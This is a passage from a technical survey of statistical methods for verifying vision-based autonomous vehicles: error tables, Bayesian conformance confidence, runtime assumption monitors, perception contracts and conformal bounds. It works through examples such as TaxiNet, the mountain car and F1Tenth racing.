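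A change of controller is harder to notice because the surroundings stay the same. The error table is partly protected from this change, since visiting one class of states more often does not alter the error rates within that class. But each row averages over a range of states, and the controller affects where in that range the vehicle is. Suppose TaxiNet mistakes right for left in 5% of images at small right-hand angles and 25% at large ones. If 80% of the images collected with a gentle controller are at small angles, the measured error rate is 9%. With a controller that turns harder, so that 80% of the images are at large angles, the rate would be 21%. That controller might also reach states for which there are no images, just as the braking study's constant-speed data include none from a car that is slowing down.

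Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this *closed-loop distribution shift* and point out that a safety measure can cause it. If engineers use recorded data to correct a robot's perception, the robot then takes different paths and views obstacles from new angles, so the data no longer match what it sees.

Their robot walks through rooms full of chairs, and they correct its object detector by enlarging every box it draws around an obstacle. To make the correction independent of the controller, they score each calibration room by the worst error across a fixed set of viewpoints. Using one score per room also avoids treating images of the same room as independent evidence. This method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres on every side, compared with 0.02 metres when they averaged over viewpoints.

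Dixit and colleagues calibrated both versions in simulation and tested them on a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. The worst-case version avoided collisions in 27 of 30 trials (90%), against a target of 85%, while the averaged version collided in half. This is encouraging evidence that the correction carries over to real images, but with only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

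### Testing an old model against new data

Peper and colleagues developed a way to check an existing error model in a new environment. They first build an interval MDP from data collected in an environment $E$, then compute an upper bound $\beta$ on its failure probability. Finally, they collect labelled data in a second environment $E'$ and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals.

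The last step uses Bayesian statistics. For each state, the engineer chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the error rates that describes her beliefs before seeing the new data. She then updates it with the new counts to get a *posterior*, which describes what she should believe after seeing them. Peper and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole rows of an error table, and start with a uniform prior, which makes all rows equally likely. If the network gave report $i$ in $n_i$ of the new images, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + n_i$. The engineer draws many rows from the posterior, and the share of rows whose entries all fall inside their intervals is the *conformance confidence* for that state.

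### What each probability in the guarantee refers to

The result for the first environment is a probability inside another probability. With $\varphi$ for the safety property, $M_E$ for the real system in environment $E$ and $\delta$ for the allowed error of the intervals, it reads

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{runs of } M_E}(\varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability concerns runs of the system, and the outer one is the familiar confidence level over the random draw of the data. For the second environment the statement becomes

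$$\Pr_{\text{posterior}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{runs of } M_{E'}}(\varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

Here the outer probability is a degree of belief. The engineer has one set of new data, and $1-\gamma$ is her confidence that the new error rates lie inside the intervals, given those data and her prior. (The printed theorem takes this probability over the random draw of the new data and names the system in $E$, but the paper's definition of validity uses the posterior, and its proof concerns the system in $E'$.)

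The allowed error $\delta$ no longer appears, because the bound holds in the new environment whenever the new error rates lie inside the intervals, even if the intervals were wrong for the old environment. As before, both statements depend on the rest of the model being correct.

### A worked example with one error rate

In the three-state taxiing chain, the network misread 20 of 100 images taken at the edge, which gives a 95% interval from 0.127 to 0.292 for the misreading rate there. If the misreading rate at the centre is fixed at 0.1, the upper limit gives a ten-step failure probability of 0.221. The engineers now take 50 labelled images at the edge of another airport's taxiway.

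With only two possible reports, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to a *beta distribution*. Starting from a uniform prior, $k$ misreadings in $n$ images give the posterior

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1).$$

The table shows how much of this posterior lies inside the 95% interval and how much lies inside a 99.9% interval computed from the same 100 original images.

| Misread at the new airport | Inside 0.127 to 0.292 (failure bound 0.221) | Inside 0.089 to 0.356 (failure bound 0.265) |
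|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10 of 50 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 20 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Wider intervals contain more of the posterior in every row, so the model is easier to validate. But they also allow a higher misreading rate during model checking, which weakens the safety bound. A stronger safety claim therefore comes with less confidence that it applies in the new environment. More data from the first environment do not remove this trade-off, because they narrow the intervals and leave less room for the new environment to differ.

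The method can give low confidence even when an airport is safer than modeled. In the first row, the network misreads only 2 of 50 images, but the confidence is 0.03 because the error rate probably lies below the interval. Here the engineers could ignore the lower limit, and their confidence that the failure bound holds would be practically 1. In a larger model, they would first need to know which errors are harmful, since one error can cancel another.

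The prior matters most when there are few new images. Suppose the engineers used the 100 original images as part of their prior for the new airport. After 20 misreadings in 50 images, their confidence in the narrower interval would be about 0.74 instead of 0.05. But they would be assuming that the two airports are alike, which is what the test is supposed to find out. A uniform prior avoids this assumption, but it isn't neutral, because it makes a misreading rate of 90% as likely as one of 10%.

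### From single states to the whole system

The uniform prior has a stronger effect when the network has many possible reports. In one of the paper's examples, there are 11 possible reports, and seven of them never occur in the 28 new observations. The prior counts as one observation of each report, so the posterior mean of the seven reports' combined probability is 7/39, or about 18%.

Suppose the original data had 100 images for that state and none of those seven reports either. At the paper's usual 5% allowed error, the upper limit on each report's probability would be about 0.059. In more than half of the posterior draws, at least one of the seven probabilities exceeds its limit, so the conformance confidence would be below 0.5 even if nothing had changed.

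Combining the states is a bigger problem because all the intervals have to hold at once. The posteriors for different states are independent, so the confidence in the whole model is the product of the confidences for each state. With 576 states at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.003.

Peper and colleagues mention the lowest confidence of any state as a conservative summary, although even this can be far above the product. In their experiments they use the median, because some states have too little data for a stable estimate. If the median is 0.7, half the states could have confidences anywhere from zero to 0.7, and these might include the states where a vehicle is most likely to fail. The median can work as a warning signal, but it is not the $1-\gamma$ of the nested guarantee.

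Engineers could avoid the product by drawing complete error tables from the posterior and computing the failure probability of each. The share of tables with a failure probability of at most $\beta$ directly estimates the probability that the system meets the safety requirement. This share would also be higher in environments with fewer harmful errors, although the uniform prior would still inflate the probabilities of errors that do not appear in the data.

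### The waypoint and mountain-car experiments

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an agent must walk to within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It has no camera and receives the waypoint's position with random noise added. In the second, the mountain car must reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. A vision network estimates the car's position from images with added noise, and the controller also receives the true speed.

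| | Waypoint | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete states | 576 | 1,008 |
| Training samples per state | 200 | 100 |
| Lower bound on the success probability | 0.69 to 0.84, from ten starting positions | 0.9991, from two states near the top |
| Validation runs | 1,000 per environment | 50 |
| Median confidence without a shift | 0.65 to 0.78 | Plotted, without figures |
| Median confidence with a shift | 0.00 | No result |

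The researchers placed each system in every state in turn to collect the training data, which avoids gaps in states the controller rarely reaches. They do not report the widths of their intervals, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If a mountain-car report occurred in 50 of 100 images, its interval at the 5% level would be about 0.28 wide. They varied the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.3, which would narrow this interval from about 0.38 to 0.23. As in the worked example, a smaller allowed error raised the conformance confidence and lowered the safety bound.

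In the waypoint experiment, the agent succeeded in every run without a shift, so the bounds are valid but loose. Both abstractions allow about five transitions for each one that the real system makes. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the states from one unit to half a unit raised the lower bound from 0.036 to 0.9998. The 0.9998 is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 to 0.84 in the table, which also come from states half a unit wide.

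To create each shift, the researchers added a constant bias to the agent's estimates. The method gave a confidence of zero in all ten shifted environments. But the smallest bias was 2.45 units, almost five times the width of a state. The agent failed in half of its runs with that bias and in 97.5% with the largest. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. Engineers would most need the test for those smaller shifts, because they could detect the large ones just as well by counting failed runs. The method is more useful when engineers can photograph a new taxiway but cannot yet risk letting the network steer on it.

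The mountain-car results provide little evidence about vision in a new environment, because no test used a different level of image noise. The bound of 0.9991 is also less impressive than it looks, because in the two states it covers, the car is already climbing at or near top speed and is about three or four steps from its goal. It does not cover building up momentum in the valley, which is the difficult part of the task.

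### Monitoring assumptions during operation

Validation before deployment covers only the conditions in the new dataset. If the light changes later, the vehicle has to detect the problem itself. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start with a proof that a system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. For each assumption, they build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate these estimates against recorded runs and then combine them, for example by multiplication.

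One test system is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading still allow it to turn in time, and that it responds normally to steering. In some runs a fin gets stuck, which breaks the second assumption. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so monitoring the assumptions was a good way to predict danger.

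When a safe moment and an unsafe one are picked at random, the multiplied estimate is higher for the safe moment 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66% for the two separate monitors. For the paper's version of the mountain car, the figures are 78% for the multiplied estimate and 70% and 67% for the separate monitors.

A monitor that overstates safety is more dangerous than one that raises false alarms. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined monitor overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold. But their bound on this second overstatement can be loose. If two monitors are each off by at most 0.1, the bound still allows the product of their outputs to be 0.35 too high. In the experiments, the product was about 0.18 too high in the worst confidence band. More cautious calibration did not fix this for the mountain car, where the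 most confident predictions became less conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final safety check.

The proof of the bound also relies on the assumptions being independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be conservative when violations share a cause.

Monitoring an error model is harder than detecting a stuck fin, because counting the network's mistakes requires knowing the vehicle's true state. Without a second sensor, the vehicle can check whether the network's successive estimates fit its motion, but a network that always places an aircraft one metre too far left would pass this check.

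A change in error rates takes time to detect, even when the true state is known perfectly. Suppose the misreading rate at the edge rises from 20% to 40%. A monitor given the new rate in advance would need about 29 readings at the edge, on average, before the evidence favoured the new rate over the old one by 20 to 1. That is fast enough to detect darkness that lasts for several minutes, but too slow to detect a patch of glare.

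### Limiting false alarms

A monitor that checks the evidence at every step has more chances to raise a false alarm, just as a team that keeps recomputing an ordinary confidence interval has more chances to be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to control the false alarm rate for systems whose safety proof uses a *barrier certificate*. This is a function $B$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system runs. If such a function exists, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of $B$ in the starting state.

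The monitor works like a gambler who bets that $B$ will rise. It starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it by

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t)]\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier observations and is small enough to keep the score from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at that level therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however often the monitor checks.

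If the error model is right and $k$ counts down with the remaining steps, the failure probability $V_k(s)$ from the backward recursion also does not rise on average. The same kind of monitor should therefore work for an error model if the true state can be measured reliably.

An alarm means that the observed run is hard to explain if the certificate is valid. It does not mean that a failure is imminent, and a failure can occur without an alarm. Suppose the model gives an initial failure probability of 0.1 that climbs steadily to 1 as the vehicle fails. The score can then reach at most 10, below the threshold of 20. This is statistically reasonable, because a single failure does not refute a model that predicts failure in one run out of ten, but it leaves the vehicle unprotected in that run.

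Lowering the threshold early in a run gives earlier alarms but also causes more false ones. With one of the settings that Cao and colleagues tested, the threshold for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate would start at 7.4 instead of 20, and the bound on false alarms would rise to 13.6% over 400 steps. They prove that no fixed schedule for changing the threshold can give earlier alarms and keep the original false-alarm guarantee for every possible system.

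*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measures how many time steps pass between an alarm and the violation it warns of, which matters more to a driver or pilot. It compares a method that assumes a limit on how far the data have shifted with one that accepts any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for monitoring safety directly, since many shifts cause no failure and a vehicle that stopped for every unfamiliar image would rarely complete a trip.

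### After an alarm

Once an assumption fails, the computed failure probability no longer applies. Ruchkin and colleagues note that verification is too slow to produce a new one during operation. The vehicle can instead switch to a backup controller, perform a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help. Cao and colleagues report that a predefined intervention reduced unsafe runs of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements.

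Another response is to repair the images. The recovery method in *Monitor and Recover* removes noise or adjusts contrast to make new images resemble the training data. This restored part of an image classifier's lost accuracy. But a network that receives repaired images needs a separate error table, because the original is based on errors on unaltered images.

A safety figure for the complete vehicle has to include the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the model bounds the failure probability at 1% while its assumptions hold, 2% of runs break them, and the monitor misses a fifth of those. If every missed violation counts as a failure, this adds 0.4%. If the monitor also raises false alarms in 5% of the other runs, the fallback takes over in about 6.5% of all runs. A fallback that fails one time in twenty then adds another 0.3%. The total is about 1.7%, and nearly half of it depends on rates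 that are not part of the error model.

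## Bounding the size of errors without modelling their distribution

Engineers can avoid estimating error probabilities by bounding how far the network's report can be from the truth. They replace each row of the error table with a set $M(s)$ of reports that the network might give in state $s$, and check the loop against every report in the set:

$$s_{t+1} \in \{\, f(s_t, \pi(y)) : y \in M(s_t) \,\}.$$

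If no sequence of reports drawn from these sets leads to a failure, the vehicle is safe for as long as the network's reports stay inside them. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often each error occurs or whether one error follows another. The hard part is finding sets small enough for the proof to succeed but large enough to contain the network's actual reports.

### How accurate the network has to be

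*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from a proof that the vehicle is safe with perfect perception, and uses it to calculate how much perception error the controller can tolerate. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every step, such as "the car never moves farther from the centre of the lane".

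Suppose a car is $d$ metres from the centre, and at each step it moves back by half the network's estimate $\hat d$ of that distance, so $d' = d - 0.5\,\hat d$. At 1 metre from the centre, any estimate between 0 and 4 metres preserves the invariant, so the estimate can safely be off by up to 1 metre in either direction. At 0.1 metres, the estimate must lie between 0 and 0.4 metres, so the tolerance shrinks to 0.1 metres, and at the centre it is zero.

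Hsieh and colleagues do this calculation for small cells of the state space. In each cell, they fit a linear function that predicts the network's typical output from the true value, which accounts for systematic bias. An optimiser then finds the output closest to this typical value that would break the invariant from some state in the cell, and $M(s)$ contains every output nearer than that. They then run the network on new labelled images and measure the fraction of outputs that fall inside $M(s)$, which they call the *precision*.

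They tested the method on LaneNet, a lane-detection network that steers a simulated electric car. The cells covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees. With 160 cells, the calculation took 18 minutes for three types of road. Precision exceeded 90% in parts of the state space but was close to zero around the lane centre, for the reason shown in the example above.

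Low precision can therefore come from the proof as well as from the network. An earlier preprint, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), used an invariant that combined the distance and heading errors into one number. The cells with low precision formed a diagonal band, along which the two errors cancel out. With an invariant based on distance alone, the band ran along the centre line instead.

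Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call such a requirement a *perception contract* and write it as a logical condition on the true value and the reported one. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that accepts every pair of true and reported values in the data. A verifier then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant, and the learning algorithm uses that pair to correct the tree. They prove that the system is safe if the network always meets the contract and the model of the environment includes every behaviour of the real environment.

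They also relax the invariant near the lane centre. In the example, suppose a car within 0.5 metres of the centre only has to stay within that distance. The tolerance at 0.1 metres from the centre then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 metres, so a network that could not meet the first contract might easily meet this one.

Later work applied contracts to harder systems. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two flight control systems, one with six state variables and one with twelve, compared with three for lane keeping. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts to find the range of environmental conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable.

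### Why precision is not a safety probability

Engineers cannot specify all possible camera images, so they can only test whether a network meets its contract. Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per cell, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true precision in any single cell is at most 0.062 below the measured value, with 90% confidence. Covering all 160 cells at once at the same confidence would require a margin of 0.111.

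Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe. They spread their test images evenly over positions and simulated conditions, but a real car spends more time in some of these than in others. A run also contains many images, and any of them could lead to a report that breaks the contract. But such a report may do no harm if the car has room to recover. They are less careful in the introduction, where they conclude that the system is safe in the cells where precision is above 90%, although up to a tenth of the reports there may break the contract.

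Engineers could use the union bound to turn precision into a failure bound. If the chance of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of 50 steps, the chance of any violation during the run is at most $50\varepsilon$, even if the violations are related. To keep this below 1%, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0002. Showing that with 90% confidence would take about 11,500 independent images per cell with no violations, drawn from the conditions the car will meet. Even if all 300 images in every cell met the contract, the bound at the same confidence would be about 38%. Watson and colleagues raise the same difficulty, noting that contracts cannot quantify the safety of a system that does not meet them.

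### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also start from the network and measure how large its errors get. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn to surround each of the network's estimates with a set that contains the true value with high probability. *Conformal prediction*, a widely used method for finding such sets, turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one.

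The engineer gives each of $N$ calibration runs a score, such as the largest position error during the run, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a bound that a new run should respect with probability $1-\alpha$, she takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine runs have worst errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.5 metres. For 80% coverage, $k = 8$ and the bound is 1.1 metres. For 90%, $k = 9$ and the bound is 2.5 metres. For 95%, $k$ would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the method gives no finite bound. At least 19 runs are necessary for 95%.

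The formula works because a new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its score is therefore at or below the eighth-smallest calibration score with probability 8/10. The runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but the errors can follow any distribution.

The 80% is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. With nine calibration runs, there is about a one in five chance that the bound covers fewer than 70% of future runs. With 1,500 runs and a 95% target, the real coverage will usually be within a percentage point of 95%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs respect the bound can use a slightly higher score as the bound, about the 1,440th instead of the 1,426th.

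### A separate bound for each region

A single bound for the whole state space has to accommodate the places where the network is worst. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and calculate a bound for each. The score of run $j$ in region $i$ is its worst error while the vehicle was there:

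$$\delta_i^{\,j} = \max_{t\,:\,x_{j,t} \in S_i} \lVert g(x_{j,t}) - y_{j,t} \rVert,$$

where $g(x)$ is the value the network should report and $y$ is the value it does report. The conformal formula, applied to these scores with an allowed error of $\alpha_i$, gives the bound $\eta_i$.

The error probabilities allowed for the regions add up to $\alpha$, so by the union bound a run respects the bounds in all regions, at every step, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The errors within a run can be related in any way, because each run contributes only its worst error in each region. The sum also doesn't depend on the length of the run. If the engineers set a separate bound for each of 90 time steps and shared the 5% equally, each step would get only 0.056%, which would require at least 1,799 runs. With seven regions, each gets 0.71%, and 139 runs through each region are enough.

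The choice of regions does not affect the validity of the guarantee as long as the engineers make it before they look at the calibration runs. It does affect how tight the bounds are. Geng and colleagues use rectangular regions and search for good boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better half of 1,000 candidate divisions, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats this 100 times. Each candidate's score is

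$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \;\sum_{x_{j,t} \in S_i} \gamma^t\, w_i\, \eta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of data points in region $i$. Lower is better. The factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ around 0.9, gives more weight to early steps, because an error there has longer to grow. (As printed, the formula counts the points in a region twice, once in the sum and once in $w_i$. This influences which regions the search prefers but does not invalidate the bounds.)

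### Computing and merging the reachable sets

Geng and colleagues then use Verisig, a verification tool, to compute *reachable sets*, which contain every state the vehicle could be in at each step if the errors stay within the bounds. Verisig represents each set as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. If none of these sets contains a failure state, the failure probability is at most $\alpha$.

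When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, different error bounds apply to its two parts, and Verisig has to follow each as a separate branch. The controller can also cause splits. The racing car in one test always steers fully left or fully right, so a set of possible reports that includes both positive and negative errors produces two branches, which can split again at the next step.

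Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches to keep it manageable. Above that limit, they group branches whose midpoints are close together and replace each group with one larger set. They build this set around the average of the group's polynomials, with an interval wide enough to include the whole group. The result still contains every state the vehicle could reach, along with some that it could not.

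### Results for the mountain car and the racing car

The first test uses the mountain car again. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels, and each run lasts 90 steps. Geng and colleagues collected 4,000 runs and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

The racing car is based on F1Tenth, like the one Watson and colleagues modelled, and takes a corner in 50 steps. Its perception system estimates its heading and distance from a reference path using 21 lidar distances. This experiment used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Both experiments had a target of 95% and compared the method with an earlier conformal method that sets a different bound for each time step.

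| Test | Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car | By time step, best result | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | By time step, best result | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

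For the mountain car, using seven regions reduced the total size by 21% compared with the best time-based result, but verification took five times as long. Using two regions gave a much worse result than the time-based bounds. Given the number of runs, the difference in coverage between 95.2% and 94.2% could be due to chance.

The reachable sets for the racing car are 0.5% smaller, a negligible improvement given that the time-based result varied between 2.469 and 2.626 m² depending on how the data were divided. The nine-region analysis guarantees a distance of 20.95 centimetres from the wall, about a centimetre more than the best time-based result. Its coverage is higher than the target, so there may be room to tighten the bounds.

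Merging branches was more useful here. Limiting the analysis to 100 branches gave the same guaranteed distance as limiting it to 500, and reduced the running time from 336 hours to 109. A limit of 25 reduced the time to 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance dropped to 9 centimetres.

Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a test under distribution shift because the network's training images had no blur. But the calibration runs included blur, so the test does not show whether the bounds would still hold if the distribution changed after calibration.

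### Distributions and bounds on the same problem

Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways whenever its network makes a large error, and returns to the centre at the next accurate reading. One or two large errors in a row are harmless, but three take it off the road. Each run has 50 readings, and the network makes a large error in 1% of all images.

The table compares a 95% conformal bound with an error model that treats errors as independent, assuming plenty of data for both.

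| How large errors occur | Runs with at least one | Real failure probability | Independent error model | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 0.005% | 0.005% | No guarantee |
| A large error follows a large error 80% of the time | 10% | 6.5% | 0.005% | No guarantee |
| Throughout 1% of runs, and never in the rest | 1% | 1% | 0.005% | At most 5% |

In the top row, the distribution gives a far better answer. More than 5% of runs contain a large error, so the conformal bound has to include large errors. The verifier must allow for three large errors in a row, because a bound on size does not limit how often they occur. Dividing the state space does not help if large errors can happen anywhere in it.

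In the bottom row, the independent model understates the risk by a factor of about 200. The conformal bound excludes large errors, because 99% of runs have none, and the guarantee of at most 5% is correct but loose. With more runs and a target of 98%, the engineers could lower it to 2%, but the method cannot lower it below the share of runs that break the bounds.

The failure probability in the middle row is 6.5%, so the conformal method correctly gives no 95% guarantee. With a target of 85%, it would bound this probability at 15%. An error model that accounted for the previous reading would give the correct figure. Modelling the distribution is therefore more useful when the engineers know how errors depend on each other, and a bound is safer otherwise. A contract that allows only small errors has a precision of 99% in all three rows, although the real failure probabilities differ by a factor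 of more than 1,000.

A different score could make the conformal method more useful in the top row. For example, the engineers could take the smallest error in each group of three consecutive readings and use the largest of these values as the run's score. Almost every run would have a low score, and the verifier could rule out three large errors in a row. To do this, the verifier would have to track recent errors, which the method of Geng and colleagues does not do.

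### What both approaches need from the data

Both approaches require labelled data from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate and a correct model of the controller and the vehicle's motion. An error table treats each image of a given state as an independent draw, while the conformal method needs independent runs. For the conformal method, the mountain car's 1,500 calibration runs therefore count as 1,500 samples, even though they contain about 135,000 images.

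A conformal bound also depends more than an error table does on how the engineers collected the data. The runs must use the same controller as the finished vehicle and start from the same mix of positions, because either can change the worst error in a run. With an error table, the model checker can calculate the failure probability for a new starting position without new images. The conformal method also needs many runs to establish a small failure probability. A bound of 0.1%, split equally among seven regions, needs at least 6,999 runs through each region. Boeing's 11,108 test images were enough to estimate an error table for TaxiNet, but at 50 images per run they would make only about 220 runs, if someone could sort them into runs at all.
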